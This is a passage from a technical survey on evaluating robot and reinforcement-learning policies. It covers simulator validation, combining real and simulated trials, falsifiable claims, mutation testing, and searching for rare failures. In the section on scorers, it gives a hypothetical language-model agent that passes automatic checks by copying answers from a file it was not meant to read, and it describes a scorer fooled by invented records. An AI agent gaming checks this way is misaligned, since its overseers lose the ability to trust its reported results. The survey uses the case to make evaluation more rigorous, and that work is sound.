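VLA-Arena ranked all five policies in their real-world order when the wording of the instructions changed, but its ranking under changes of appearance had a Spearman correlation of zero with the real-world ranking. An evaluator who relied on its average correlation of 0.725 might use it to choose a policy for a room with changing light, even though its rankings were least informative under changes of appearance.

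The study also compares which changes reduce performance most in each simulator and on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects caused the largest drops, followed by changed layouts. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena changed layouts caused much larger drops than unfamiliar objects.

Fine-tuning the policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's average correlation with real results from 0.785 to 0.878. With twenty, the pattern of failures in simulation matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers chose ten by comparing several amounts against the real results, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new policies. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, so the simulator no longer tests the original one.

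### What a high correlation can establish

A correlation across only three policies is weak evidence that a simulator predicts real performance. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. A random ranking of the three would be exactly right one time in six. Sato and colleagues' results are encouraging, but neither task alone could show whether the agreement came from a good simulator or from chance. Even REALM's correlation of 0.88 for unfamiliar objects, based on five policies, has an approximate 95% interval from 0 to 0.99. With eight policies, as in RoboWorld, a chance correlation above 0.9 is very unlikely.

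Some correlations also depend on a few trials. On SimFoundry's trash task, the real success rates of three policies were 48%, 20% and 0%, and the simulated rates were 4%, 0% and 0%. The reported correlation is 0.910, but 4% of 25 trials is a single success. If that trial had failed, every simulated score would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined.

A high correlation is easier to get when policies differ widely in quality. On the task of putting a marker in a cup, five policies had real success rates of 92%, 88%, 88%, 40% and 28%, and SimFoundry's correlation was 0.995. Most of that correlation comes from separating the three strong policies from the two weak ones. The real scores of the strong policies differ by only one success in 25, so the experiment gives almost no evidence of whether the simulator could pick the best of them. Developers usually need to choose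 between policies this close, such as two versions of the same model.

Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to move RoboArena's scenes into spacecraft, mine tunnels, underwater stations and other unusual settings, then ran the eight policies there in the world model. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that world models could test policies before deployment in such places, but no robot ran in any of them. The correlation is more likely high because the policies differ so much in quality that almost any reasonable set of scenes would rank them similarly.

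The correlation between simulated and real performance also depends on which policies are compared. SimFoundry's correlation of 0.915 on the marker task comes from three policies trained on real demonstrations. In the paper's results for six versions of π0 and π0.5 on the same task, trained on simulated data, real data or both, the correlation is only 0.31. A simulator validated on policies trained without it may not compare them fairly with policies trained inside it.

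Matching the starting conditions also helps simulated results agree with real ones. Sato and colleagues put the objects in the same positions in both settings, and RoboWorld starts from the first camera images of real RoboArena trials. This is a sensible way to test the simulator itself, because differences in starting position cannot cause the results to disagree. But it does not show that the simulator can predict performance in a room that nobody has photographed. SimFoundry's test was a little harder, because it matched the range of starting positions but not the position in each trial.

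Errors in the real scores, by contrast, tend to lower the correlation. *A Practical Recipe* has 45 real trials per policy for each type of perturbation, so a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even a perfect simulator would not correlate perfectly with scores that noisy, so some of the low correlations may be due to noise in the real trials.

### Combining real and simulated trials

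Even a reliable ranking does not tell a buyer how often one policy will succeed. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, introduced SureSim to estimate that from a few real trials and many simulated ones:

1. Draw n + N situations at random from those that the claim covers, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in every simulated copy.
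3. Choose n of the situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot as well.
4. Average the difference between the real and simulated scores over these n pairs.
5. Add this correction to the average simulated score over all n + N situations.

With Yᵢ for a real score and fᵢ for the matching simulated score, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

where the left-hand sum covers the n pairs and the right-hand one covers all the simulations. If the simulator is 10 points too pessimistic everywhere, the correction adds 10 points back.

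In one experiment, a policy trained by imitation to pick up a tomato had to pick up other objects. On 60 objects, its average score was 0.246 on the robot and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. Adding this difference to 0.175, the average over those simulations and 700 more, gives an estimate of 0.233 for the average score on the robot. SureSim then computes a confidence interval with a method that works for any number of trials and any scores with known limits. The method does not require an accurate simulator, but a poor one makes the interval wider.

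SureSim's 90% interval for this policy was 0.160 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from real trials alone. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so real trials alone would need about 82 objects to match SureSim's result with 60. Each object required five robot runs.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
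|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

More simulation cannot raise these savings much, because only real trials can make the correction more precise. Once there are many simulated trials, the average simulated score is already precise, and almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, whose variance is Var(Y − f)/n. Real trials alone give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so SureSim helps only when Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y).

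The variance formula given earlier for paired trials implies that, when real and simulated scores have equal variance, simulation saves real trials only if their correlation is above 0.5. The variances in the table would allow savings of at most 48% for the tomato policy and 35% for π0 with four positions. The actual savings are smaller, partly because the difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, and a method that guarantees its interval has to allow for that wider range.

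The correlations in this table compare one policy's simulated and real scores across situations, whereas the validation studies compare scores across policies. A simulator can predict one kind of variation well and the other poorly. With π0, most of the predictable variation came from one difficult starting position. On the other positions, the policy scored 0.983 on the robot, which left almost no variation to predict, and the correlation disappeared. Badithela and colleagues recommend checking that the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores before running simulations on a large scale.

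SureSim's guarantee also requires the extra simulated situations to come from the same population as the real ones. The experiments took extra objects from a public library of 3D models, after removing unsuitable ones. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. This difference lowers the estimate to about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. If the library objects are harder, the interval applies to a slightly different population from the real objects in the laboratory.

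### Running a physical trial

SureSim and the validation studies treat physical results as ground truth, so careless physical trials undermine both. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a 2024 guide to best practice for physical trials, Kress-Gazit and others ask researchers to report the experimental conditions, use other measures alongside the success rate, analyse the results statistically and describe the failures.

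A sound comparison of two policies starts with written success criteria. In SimFoundry's trash task, a trial succeeds only if the robot opens the bin, picks up the cup, puts it inside and closes the bin. Evaluators should also decide in advance how to score awkward cases, such as a cup that bounces off the rim into the bin, and which faults allow the operator to repeat a trial. Otherwise, an operator may be more lenient with the policy they hope will win.

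Both policies should face the same starting conditions. Ranawaka and colleagues divide each object's starting area into a 5 × 5 grid, use each of the 25 positions once, and keep the positions and rotations the same for every policy. The evaluator can then compare the policies position by position, which gives the benefit of pairing described earlier.

The order of the trials should be random. If policy A runs in the morning and policy B in the afternoon, any difference in their results may come from the daylight, a warmer motor or a worn gripper pad. A simple remedy is to run both policies at each position and toss a coin to decide which goes first.

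Blinding prevents the operator's expectations from affecting the result. The operator places the objects first, and a computer then secretly selects the policy, so the operator can't give one policy an easier start. If the operator can recognize a policy by its movements, someone who doesn't know which policies are being compared can score the video instead.

The report should give the number of trials, an interval for each success rate, and the step where each failed trial went wrong. In the marker task, π0.5 could almost always finish once the drawer was open. A developer couldn't tell this from its overall real-world success rate of 60%, but with a count of failures at each step would know to work on opening drawers.

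### Comparing policies across many laboratories

Even a careful trial in one laboratory covers only that laboratory's tables, objects and lighting. RoboArena, which Atreya and others introduced in 2025, distributes trials across many sites that use the same DROID robot. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies in turn without knowing their identities, and records which did better. Evaluators don't need to reproduce a standard scene, because both policies in a comparison are tested in the same one.

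The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn such results into a ranking. It gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Suppose policy A beats policy B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B beats policy C in 20 of 30. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, or an 86% chance that A wins, even if the two have never been compared directly. Evaluators can therefore add a new policy to the ranking without comparing it with every older one.

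The prediction fails if the policies' relative strengths depend on the task. For instance, C might beat A at folding cloth even though A wins most comparisons with rigid objects. The ranking also depends on which tasks the evaluators choose, so someone with a different mix of tasks may need a different policy. Winning a comparison also does not mean that a policy is good enough to use, because two policies that succeed in 10% and 20% of trials can produce the same preferences as two that succeed in 80% and 90%.

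## Stating claims about a policy so that a test can refute them

Careful trials do not help much if a developer describes the result in words that no trial could contradict. For example, no number of falls can refute the claim that "the policy is robust" if the developer can decide afterwards which falls count.

### Popper's criterion and Mayo's severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) asked in *Science* what separates a scientific theory from one that only looks scientific. Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that stars near the edge of the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Observations in 1919 showed this shift, but if they had shown none, they would have refuted the theory. Alfred Adler's psychology could not be refuted in this way, because feelings of inferiority could explain both one man's attempt to drown a child and another man's attempt to save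 the child.

Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. He also argued that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that someone without the theory would have expected a different result. For a policy, a risky claim is one that a simple alternative would fail. On the trade-data benchmark that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined, two leading language-model agents scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The claim that an agent scores above 95 there is refutable but hardly risky, since the script also meets it.

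The philosopher Deborah Mayo expressed this idea in statistical terms. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises her 2018 work, a claim gains credibility by passing a severe test, one that would probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one. For a test with a pass mark, this amounts to

Severity = P(the policy fails the test, given that the claim is false)

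A test can be large without being severe. A million ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far end, would not test the claim that an agent seeks the coin, because an agent that only heads for the far end would also pass.

### Four kinds of claim

| Kind | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Succeeds at least 90% of the time under distribution D | More failures than a limit fixed in advance |
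| Universal | Never enters region X | One confirmed entry |
| Comparative | Succeeds more often than policy B on a given set of tasks | A confidence interval for the difference that lies wholly below zero |
| Explanatory | Avoids enemies because it detects them | The policy behaves differently from what the explanation predicts when someone moves or removes the enemies |

No result strictly contradicts a statistical claim, because even a very good policy could fail a hundred times in a row by chance. The evaluator therefore has to decide how unlikely a result must be to count as a refutation. Suppose the claim is a success rate of at least 90% and the plan is 100 trials. A policy that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has a 4% chance of 84 or fewer successes, so it is reasonable to treat 84 or fewer as a refutation. A policy with a true rate of 80% would fail this test 87% of the time, but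 one with a true rate of 85% would fail only 43% of the time, so a pass is much stronger evidence against a true rate of 80% than against one of 85%.

Establishing the claim would take at least 96 successes, which a policy with a true success rate of 90% achieves only about 2% of the time. A result from 85 to 95 neither refutes nor establishes the claim, and the power calculations given earlier show how many more trials would help to settle it.

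A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, such as the claim that a policy never enters region X. No number of episodes without a violation can prove the claim, because they only put an upper limit on how often the policy enters X. It therefore makes sense to search for situations that might cause a violation instead of sampling typical ones. By contrast, a single success proves a claim about what a policy *can* do. One video of a robot folding a towel shows that it can fold a towel, even if it later fails a thousand times, but the video provides very little evidence about how often the robot will succeed.

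A comparative claim has to name the tasks. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. The claim should also name the settings, because DQN's scores depended heavily on frame skip, the number of frames for which the emulator repeats each action. If the size of the advantage matters, the claim should state it. "A beats B by at least five points" is a stronger claim than "A beats B", and an interval for the difference that lies wholly below five points refutes it even if A is slightly better.

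An average score cannot refute an explanation of a policy's behaviour, because policies that behave quite differently can earn the same score. For a test to refute it, the explanation has to predict what the policy will do after a particular change, as the tunnelling claim did for the edited Breakout boards.

### Rewriting "the policy is robust"

The walking robot's developer can make the vague claim refutable by adding one detail at a time. Each detail removes a way to defend the claim after a bad result.

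| Detail | Wording added | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Policy file W17, with no further training, | "The new version has fixed that." |
| Environment set | on a dry vinyl floor, with a load drawn evenly from 0 to 4 kilograms, | "That floor was unusual." |
| Perturbation range | after one sideways push, drawn evenly from 5 to 10 newton-seconds, at a random moment in its stride, | "That push was unreasonable." |
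| Scorer | touches the floor only with its feet for five seconds, as judged from video by someone who does not know the strength of the push, | "It stumbled, but it didn't really fall." |
| Threshold | in at least 90% of trials. | "Nobody promised that it would never fall." |
| Sample size | There are 100 trials. 84 or fewer successes refute the claim, and 96 or more establish it. | "That was bad luck." |
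| Stopping rule | The evaluator stops early only at the sixteenth failure, and repeats a trial only if the pushing device misfires. | "It was just getting going." |

Stopping at the sixteenth failure does no harm, because 85 successes are then out of reach.

The finished claim is much narrower than "the policy is robust", but a policy could satisfy it and still fail under the strongest pushes. A robot that withstands every push below 9.5 newton-seconds and falls after every stronger one would succeed in 90% of trials. If the strongest pushes are the ones that matter, the developer needs a separate claim about pushes of 10 newton-seconds.

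### Escaping a refutation

Popper pointed out that a theory's admirers can always rescue it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it after the fact, but that doing so lowers its scientific standing. Developers can do the same for a policy in several ways.

A developer can change the claim's range after the test. Suppose the robot falls in 20 of the 100 trials, 17 times after pushes above 8 newton-seconds. The developer then says the claim was only meant to cover pushes up to 8 newton-seconds. The narrower claim may well be true, but testing it requires new trials, because the developer chose the limit by looking at where the falls occurred in the first 100.

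When a policy fails a simulated test, its defenders can blame the simulator. Sometimes they are right, because every simulated test is a test of the simulator as well as the policy. But if they dismiss a robot's falls because the simulated floor was too slippery, they cannot cite its successes on the same floor as evidence for the policy. A good excuse can also be tested. If wrong friction caused the falls, then measuring the real floor's friction and correcting the simulator should get rid of most of them. If most of the falls remain, the excuse is wrong too.

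The developer can also redefine success, for example by counting a trial as successful if the robot falls but gets up within ten seconds. That may be a better definition for a delivery robot. The developer should then apply it to every policy in the comparison and collect new trials, because the new definition was based on the old results.

Writing the claim down before the trials closes all three routes, or at least makes their use visible. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) describes Registered Reports, a format used by some scientific journals in which researchers commit, before collecting any data, to the outcomes that would confirm or contradict their hypothesis. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, has a similar requirement. If developers conclude from low scores on easy tests that a model is below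 a risk threshold, they must state which results would have shown it was above the threshold. The standard also calls for them to report whether they registered these interpretations in advance.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that AI researchers usually start from a reproducible baseline and explore, and that successful results seldom come from confirming a prediction. Exploring is a legitimate way to find claims worth testing, but it is misleading to present a pattern found by exploring as if it had survived a test.

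### Why the scorer and the test setup belong in the claim

Suppose a language-model agent attempts 100 programming tasks. It completes 45 honestly and passes the automatic check on another 20 by copying the answers from a file it was not meant to read. Its success rate is 65% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as successes, 45% if they count as failures, and 56% (45 of 80) if they are left out. The claim "completes at least half of the tasks" is false only if the cheating runs count as failures. Running more tasks would not settle the claim until someone specified how to count those runs.

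The test setup can matter just as much. A language-model agent runs inside a scaffold, software that connects the model to its tools and may make some of its decisions. On the trade-data benchmark, the usual scaffold repeats failed requests, removes duplicate records and submits the result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues compared it with a minimal scaffold that leaves all of this to the model, and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. On one task, all seven models they tested scored a perfect 1.0 with the usual scaffold. With the minimal scaffold, four models still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o averaged 0.4 over five runs and the other two scored 0. The claim "GPT-4o scores at least 0.95 on this task" therefore passes the test with the usual scaffold but not with the minimal one, because each score describes a model together with a scaffold. A buyer who will use the usual scaffold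 may care more about the higher score, while someone comparing the models themselves needs the lower one.

A scorer named in advance can still measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues registered a prediction that agents do worse when disturbances grow stronger as the agent makes progress than when they stay constant at the same average strength. Under the scorer they had named, the results confirmed the prediction for one of three models, GPT-5, with a difference of 0.011 and a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.023. When they compared the data submitted in those same episodes with the correct data, the difference disappeared. The scorer had graded the form of each submission, so it gave an invented set of records 0.987, the same score as the correct set. Checking the scorer beforehand on a few answers already known to be right or wrong would have exposed the problem.

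### Measuring the strength of a test

Evaluators can check a whole test in a similar way, using mutation testing from software engineering. Engineers make many copies of a program, plant one fault in each, and run their tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program.

Mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that could have been killed

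For ordinary software, *Where Does the Budget Go?* (2026) cites evidence that this score correlates well with the detection of real faults.

Reinforcement learning makes "distinguishes" harder to define, because changing only the training seed also produces a different policy. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, trained 20 healthy agents and 20 faulty ones for each fault, such as a wrong loss function or noise in the reward. They then compared three definitions of a kill:

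- The faulty agent earns less than 90% of its healthy counterpart's reward in at least 80% of pairs.
- A statistical test finds a difference between the rewards of the two groups.
- The faulty agents differ from the healthy ones more than the healthy ones differ among themselves.

For PPO agents learning to balance a pole on a cart, the same test environment killed 6, 8 or 10 of the same 12 mutants, depending on how "killed" was defined. A claim that includes a mutation score therefore needs to state which definition was used.

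Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, based their faults on mistakes that developers had discussed online or fixed in their code, such as too little training or a poor discount factor. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train ten normal agents with different seeds.
2. Plant a fault and train ten faulty agents with the same seeds, so that each has a healthy twin.
3. Run both twins from a set of starting positions and count their successes and failures.
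4. Count the faulty twin as killed if Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such counts, gives p < 0.05.
5. Leave out the pairs in which the healthy twin failed more often, and calculate the share of the remaining pairs that the tests killed.

With n pairs, of which w drop out at the last step, the mutation score is

MS = average over all faults and settings of [ pairs killed / (n − w) ]

The score excludes faults that make no detectable difference even on the starting positions from training. It also excludes faults so severe that the faulty agent fails more than 90% of the training episodes its twin completes.

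The researchers calculated this score for a deliberately weak set of tests and a strong one. The weak set contained the 50 of 200 random starting positions that the healthy agent handled most easily. The strong set contained positions where a neural network predicted the faulty agent would fail.

| Task and algorithm | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 |
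| LunarLander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The score separates weak tests from strong ones well on LunarLander and Parking. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, even the strong tests missed at least 83% of the faults. The paper's summary measure, the difference between the two scores divided by the strong score, does not show this. It reaches its maximum of 1 on Humanoid with SAC because the weak tests detected no faults. The strong tests also had advantages that a developer's tests might not have. They used 100 starting positions instead of 50, which makes small differences easier to detect, and the network that chose them had learned to predict each faulty agent's failures.

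A high mutation score can mean only that the mutants were easy to kill. Thomas and colleagues ran their weak and strong test sets on mutants from Tambon and colleagues' tool, and both sets killed 90% of the mutants on CartPole with DQN.

Mutation testing also misses any fault that the healthy agents share. If every CoinRun agent has learned to run to the end of the level, the healthy agents and the mutants have the same wrong goal, and comparing them will not reveal it. And the score covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

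Tests that check what a system should do can also miss faults in what it should not do. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) planted 983 detectable faults in systems of cooperating language-model agents. The best ordinary test suite scored 0.717. It tended to miss faults that removed a restriction, because the agents rarely did what the restriction had forbidden unless a test prompted them to. A test of the claim "never enters region X" should likewise give the policy a reason to enter X.

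Both studies retrain the agents, so their scores apply to tests of a training process. To check the push test for one frozen policy, an evaluator could weaken a motor or delay the robot's commands and see whether the test detects the fault. The faulty robot must violate the claim, and the evaluator needs many simulated trials to confirm that it does. If the robot still withstands 90% of the pushes, it should pass the test.

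### Can falsifiability be graded?

Popper thought that testability comes in degrees and that a theory is better the more it rules out. Some claims about policies can be ranked this way. "At least 90% success at every push strength up to 10 newton-seconds" rules out more than "at least 80% at every strength up to 5", because any result that refutes the second claim also refutes the first. But "at least 95% up to 5" and "at least 80% up to 10" can't be ranked this way, because a policy could satisfy either one and violate the other. Giving every claim a single falsifiability score would require deciding how many percentage points of success are worth one newton-second of push strength, which depends on what the robot is for.

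A claim can be refutable in principle but impractical to test. "Falls less than once in a million hours of walking" rules out many possible results, but one robot would have to walk without a break for 114 years just to complete a million hours.

The strength of a test is easier to quantify than the falsifiability of a claim, provided the number is reported with the success rate or set of faults it was measured against. The 100-push test has an 87% chance of catching a policy whose true success rate is 80%, and Thomas and colleagues' strong Parking tests caught 95% of one set of planted faults in SAC agents. Neither figure measures how falsifiable the claim is, but an evaluator can judge that directly by asking the developer, before the trials, which result would make them withdraw the claim.

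## Searching for failures and proving their absence

A single failure refutes a universal claim, such as that a robot never falls, but random trials can take a very long time to produce one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five policies to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. The policy with the median failure rate fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator using random starting positions would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the policy was trained on, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. A test of ordinary length would almost certainly have shown none.

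The problem is worse for physical systems. By the rule of three, a car maker would need about 300 million miles without a crash to show that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and it would have to repeat the test after retraining the policy.

An evaluator can search for failures in the situations most likely to cause them. For some policies and requirements, a mathematical proof can also rule out failures.

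### Turning a requirement into a number

A search works best when it can tell a near miss from a comfortable success. Engineers get this information from signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about how quantities change over time. Its most common operators are G, meaning "always", and F, meaning "eventually". The rule that a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres away from people becomes

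G (d ≥ 0.5)

where d is the distance to the nearest person. A program can then compute a satisfaction margin for any run, a signed number that says by how much the run meets or violates the rule. (The temporal-logic literature calls this number "robustness" and the search for violations "falsification".) At each step the margin is d − 0.5. The margin of the whole run is the smallest of these values, because one violation is enough to break an "always" rule:

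ρ = min (d_t − 0.5) over all steps t

Here are two runs of three steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Margin of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance | 1.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.6 m | |
| Run A, d − 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Run B, distance | 1.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.4 m | |
| Run B, d − 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Run A obeys the rule with 10 centimetres to spare, and run B breaks it by 10 centimetres. Run A would get the same pass-or-fail score as a run in which the robot never came within five metres of anyone. The margin shows that a small change to run A might cause a violation.

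Other rules combine margins in a similar way. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Counterexample search is then a minimisation over the starting state x₀ and the disturbances w:

minimise ρ(run of π from x₀ under w)

If the result is negative, the search has found a counterexample, and anyone with the same simulator can replay it.

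Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test sets seven throttle positions and three brake positions, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at only the first three points, the car reaches 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, a margin of −0.2.

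The margin does not always guide the search. When a rule concerns which gear the car is in, the margin stays the same over a wide range of inputs and then jumps. Differences in scale also cause trouble, because a margin in thousands of engine revolutions can mask one in metres. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) deals with the difference in scale by converting every margin to a time, for instance by dividing distances by the ship's maximum speed.

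### Rules that a policy can satisfy by doing nothing

Müller and colleagues tested ship-steering policies trained with PPO. Traffic rules at sea have an if-then form. For example, if another vessel is on a crossing course, the ship must turn within a certain time. A ship that never meets another vessel satisfies this rule vacuously. The search therefore first adjusts the other vessel's movements until an encounter occurs, then looks for a violation. The other vessel must also obey its own traffic rules, so that it can't force the policy into an impossible position.

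The table gives averages for policies from ten seeds that had trained only on random scenarios:

| Test scenarios | Runs with an encounter | Compliance in all runs | Compliance in runs with an encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.0% | 95.7% | 78.3% |
| From the search | 66.1% | 57.6% | 35.9% |

The 95.7% figure looks reassuring mainly because the rules did not apply in four-fifths of the runs. When they did apply, the policies broke them in more than a fifth of random encounters and in nearly two-thirds of those found by search.

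The search had produced these scenarios while training other policies to obey the rules, so a search directed at the policies in the table might find still more violations. On the other hand, the search picked scenarios for their difficulty, so 35.9% does not estimate how often the ship would obey the rules at sea.

### Learning where a policy fails

Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the humanoid fell, so they could not guide their search by how close it came to falling. They trained a second network to predict the probability that the policy would fail from a given starting position. Because a good policy hardly ever fails, they took examples of failure from earlier in the same training run, when the policy was weaker and fell much more often. The network also receives a number indicating how far training had progressed.

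The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw many starting positions at random from the usual distribution.
2. Compute the predicted probability of failure for each, which takes far less time than an episode.
3. Run the policy from the position with the highest prediction.
4. Repeat with new positions until the policy fails.

The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure. Each entry is the median for five policies, with the range in brackets. In the driving task, a failure is any collision with a wall.

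| Task | Random starts | Starts chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

On the humanoid task, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Every starting position comes from the ordinary distribution, so these failures can't be blamed on an unfair test.

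The method assumes that strong policies fail in much the same situations as weak ones. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor has no examples of it and will direct the search elsewhere.

### From failures found to a failure rate

A policy that falls within 33 chosen episodes does not fall once in 33 ordinary ones. Importance sampling corrects for the choice. The evaluator draws starting positions from a distribution q that favours difficult ones, and weights each result by how much more often q produces that position than the ordinary distribution p does:

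P̂ = (1/n) Σ [ p(Xᵢ) / q(Xᵢ) ] × Cᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the starting position of episode i, and Cᵢ is 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise. A position that q makes ten times as common counts one-tenth as much, so the estimate is unbiased for any q that gives some chance to every position from which the policy can fail.

Suppose 1% of starting positions are hard, and the policy fails from 10% of those and never from easy ones. The true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, the evaluator expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If half the episodes start from hard positions instead, there will be about 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%, the true rate. The standard error falls from 0.1 percentage points to 0.014, and ordinary sampling would need over 50 times as many episodes to match it.

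If f(x) is the true probability of failure from position x, the best choice of q is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). Uesato and colleagues put the predictor's output in place of f. They then measured how many episodes it takes to land within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time:

| Task | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

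For the humanoid, this is a 34-fold saving, compared with 3,100-fold for finding a single fall. The saving is smaller because the evaluator has to sample every weak spot to estimate the rate, but needs to know only one to find a fall.

With a bad predictor, the estimate can be misleading even though it is unbiased. If q almost never selects a position from which the policy often fails, most evaluations will miss that failure and give a rate that is too low. Occasionally an evaluation will include the failure, give it an enormous weight and produce a rate that is far too high. These errors average out over many evaluations, but the evaluator runs only one. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

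The same estimates can help choose between policies. Even after 500,000 episodes, ordinary sampling found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training, so it could not rank those 36. The policy chosen with importance sampling failed less than a third as often as the one chosen with ordinary sampling.

### Starting from dangerous positions

Another way to find rare failures is to place the policy directly in dangerous situations. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) does this for agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search program with no learning first looks for any sequence of moves that completes the level. When a sequence ends in death, the program backs up and tries another move. A boundary state is a state on the successful path from which some other move leads to certain death.

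The evaluator replays the successful moves up to a point at or near a boundary state, hands control to the policy, and checks whether it survives the next few seconds. Because the environment and the agent may both behave randomly, the evaluator runs each test several times. The search program also has to repeat its moves. If the rarest outcome of a move has a probability of 10%, the program needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it.

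Every test starts on a path known to lead to the goal, so a test rarely fails because the position was hopeless. But the path is only one way through the level, and the policy might never take it, so a failure there may not matter for ordinary play, as with Littman's edited games.

In many environments, nobody knows whether any policy could succeed from a given state. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues get around this by comparing two states, one of which is known to be at least as easy as the other. For example, removing an obstacle from a road can't make the road harder to drive. If the policy does worse without the obstacle, it has a fault there, because whatever it did with the obstacle present would have worked without it too.

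Chance can also make a policy do worse in an easier state. Eniser and colleagues therefore run both states N times and report a fault only if the easier one gives the lower return in every pair of runs. If the two states were equally hard, this would happen by chance with a probability of about 1 in 2ᴺ. With ten runs of each state, that is about one false alarm per thousand pairs of states, and their test pools contain 500 or 1,000 pairs.

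### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, changes a few starting inputs at random and keeps the most promising results for further changes. Many fuzzers for neural networks keep inputs that increase coverage, a measure of how much of the network's possible behaviour the tests have exercised. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, point out the underlying assumption that wider coverage makes errors more likely to turn up.

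The assumption that seeking unfamiliar behaviour helps to find failures has not held up well for policies. MDPFuzz (Pang and others, 2022) changes the starting situation of an episode and favours situations that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Pang and others compared versions with and without this coverage guidance in twelve-hour tests on four tasks, and concluded that the guidance helped to find failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and others (2024) reimplemented the method from scratch and tested it on the same four tasks and three new ones. In most cases, the version without coverage guidance found more failures.

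*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that makes such comparisons easier. It wraps the two functions that nearly every reinforcement learning environment uses to reset an episode and advance it by a step. This lets a tester change the starting state, tamper with observations or record each action without rewriting the environment. The tool does not yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with separate simulators such as CARLA, which researchers use for self-driving cars.

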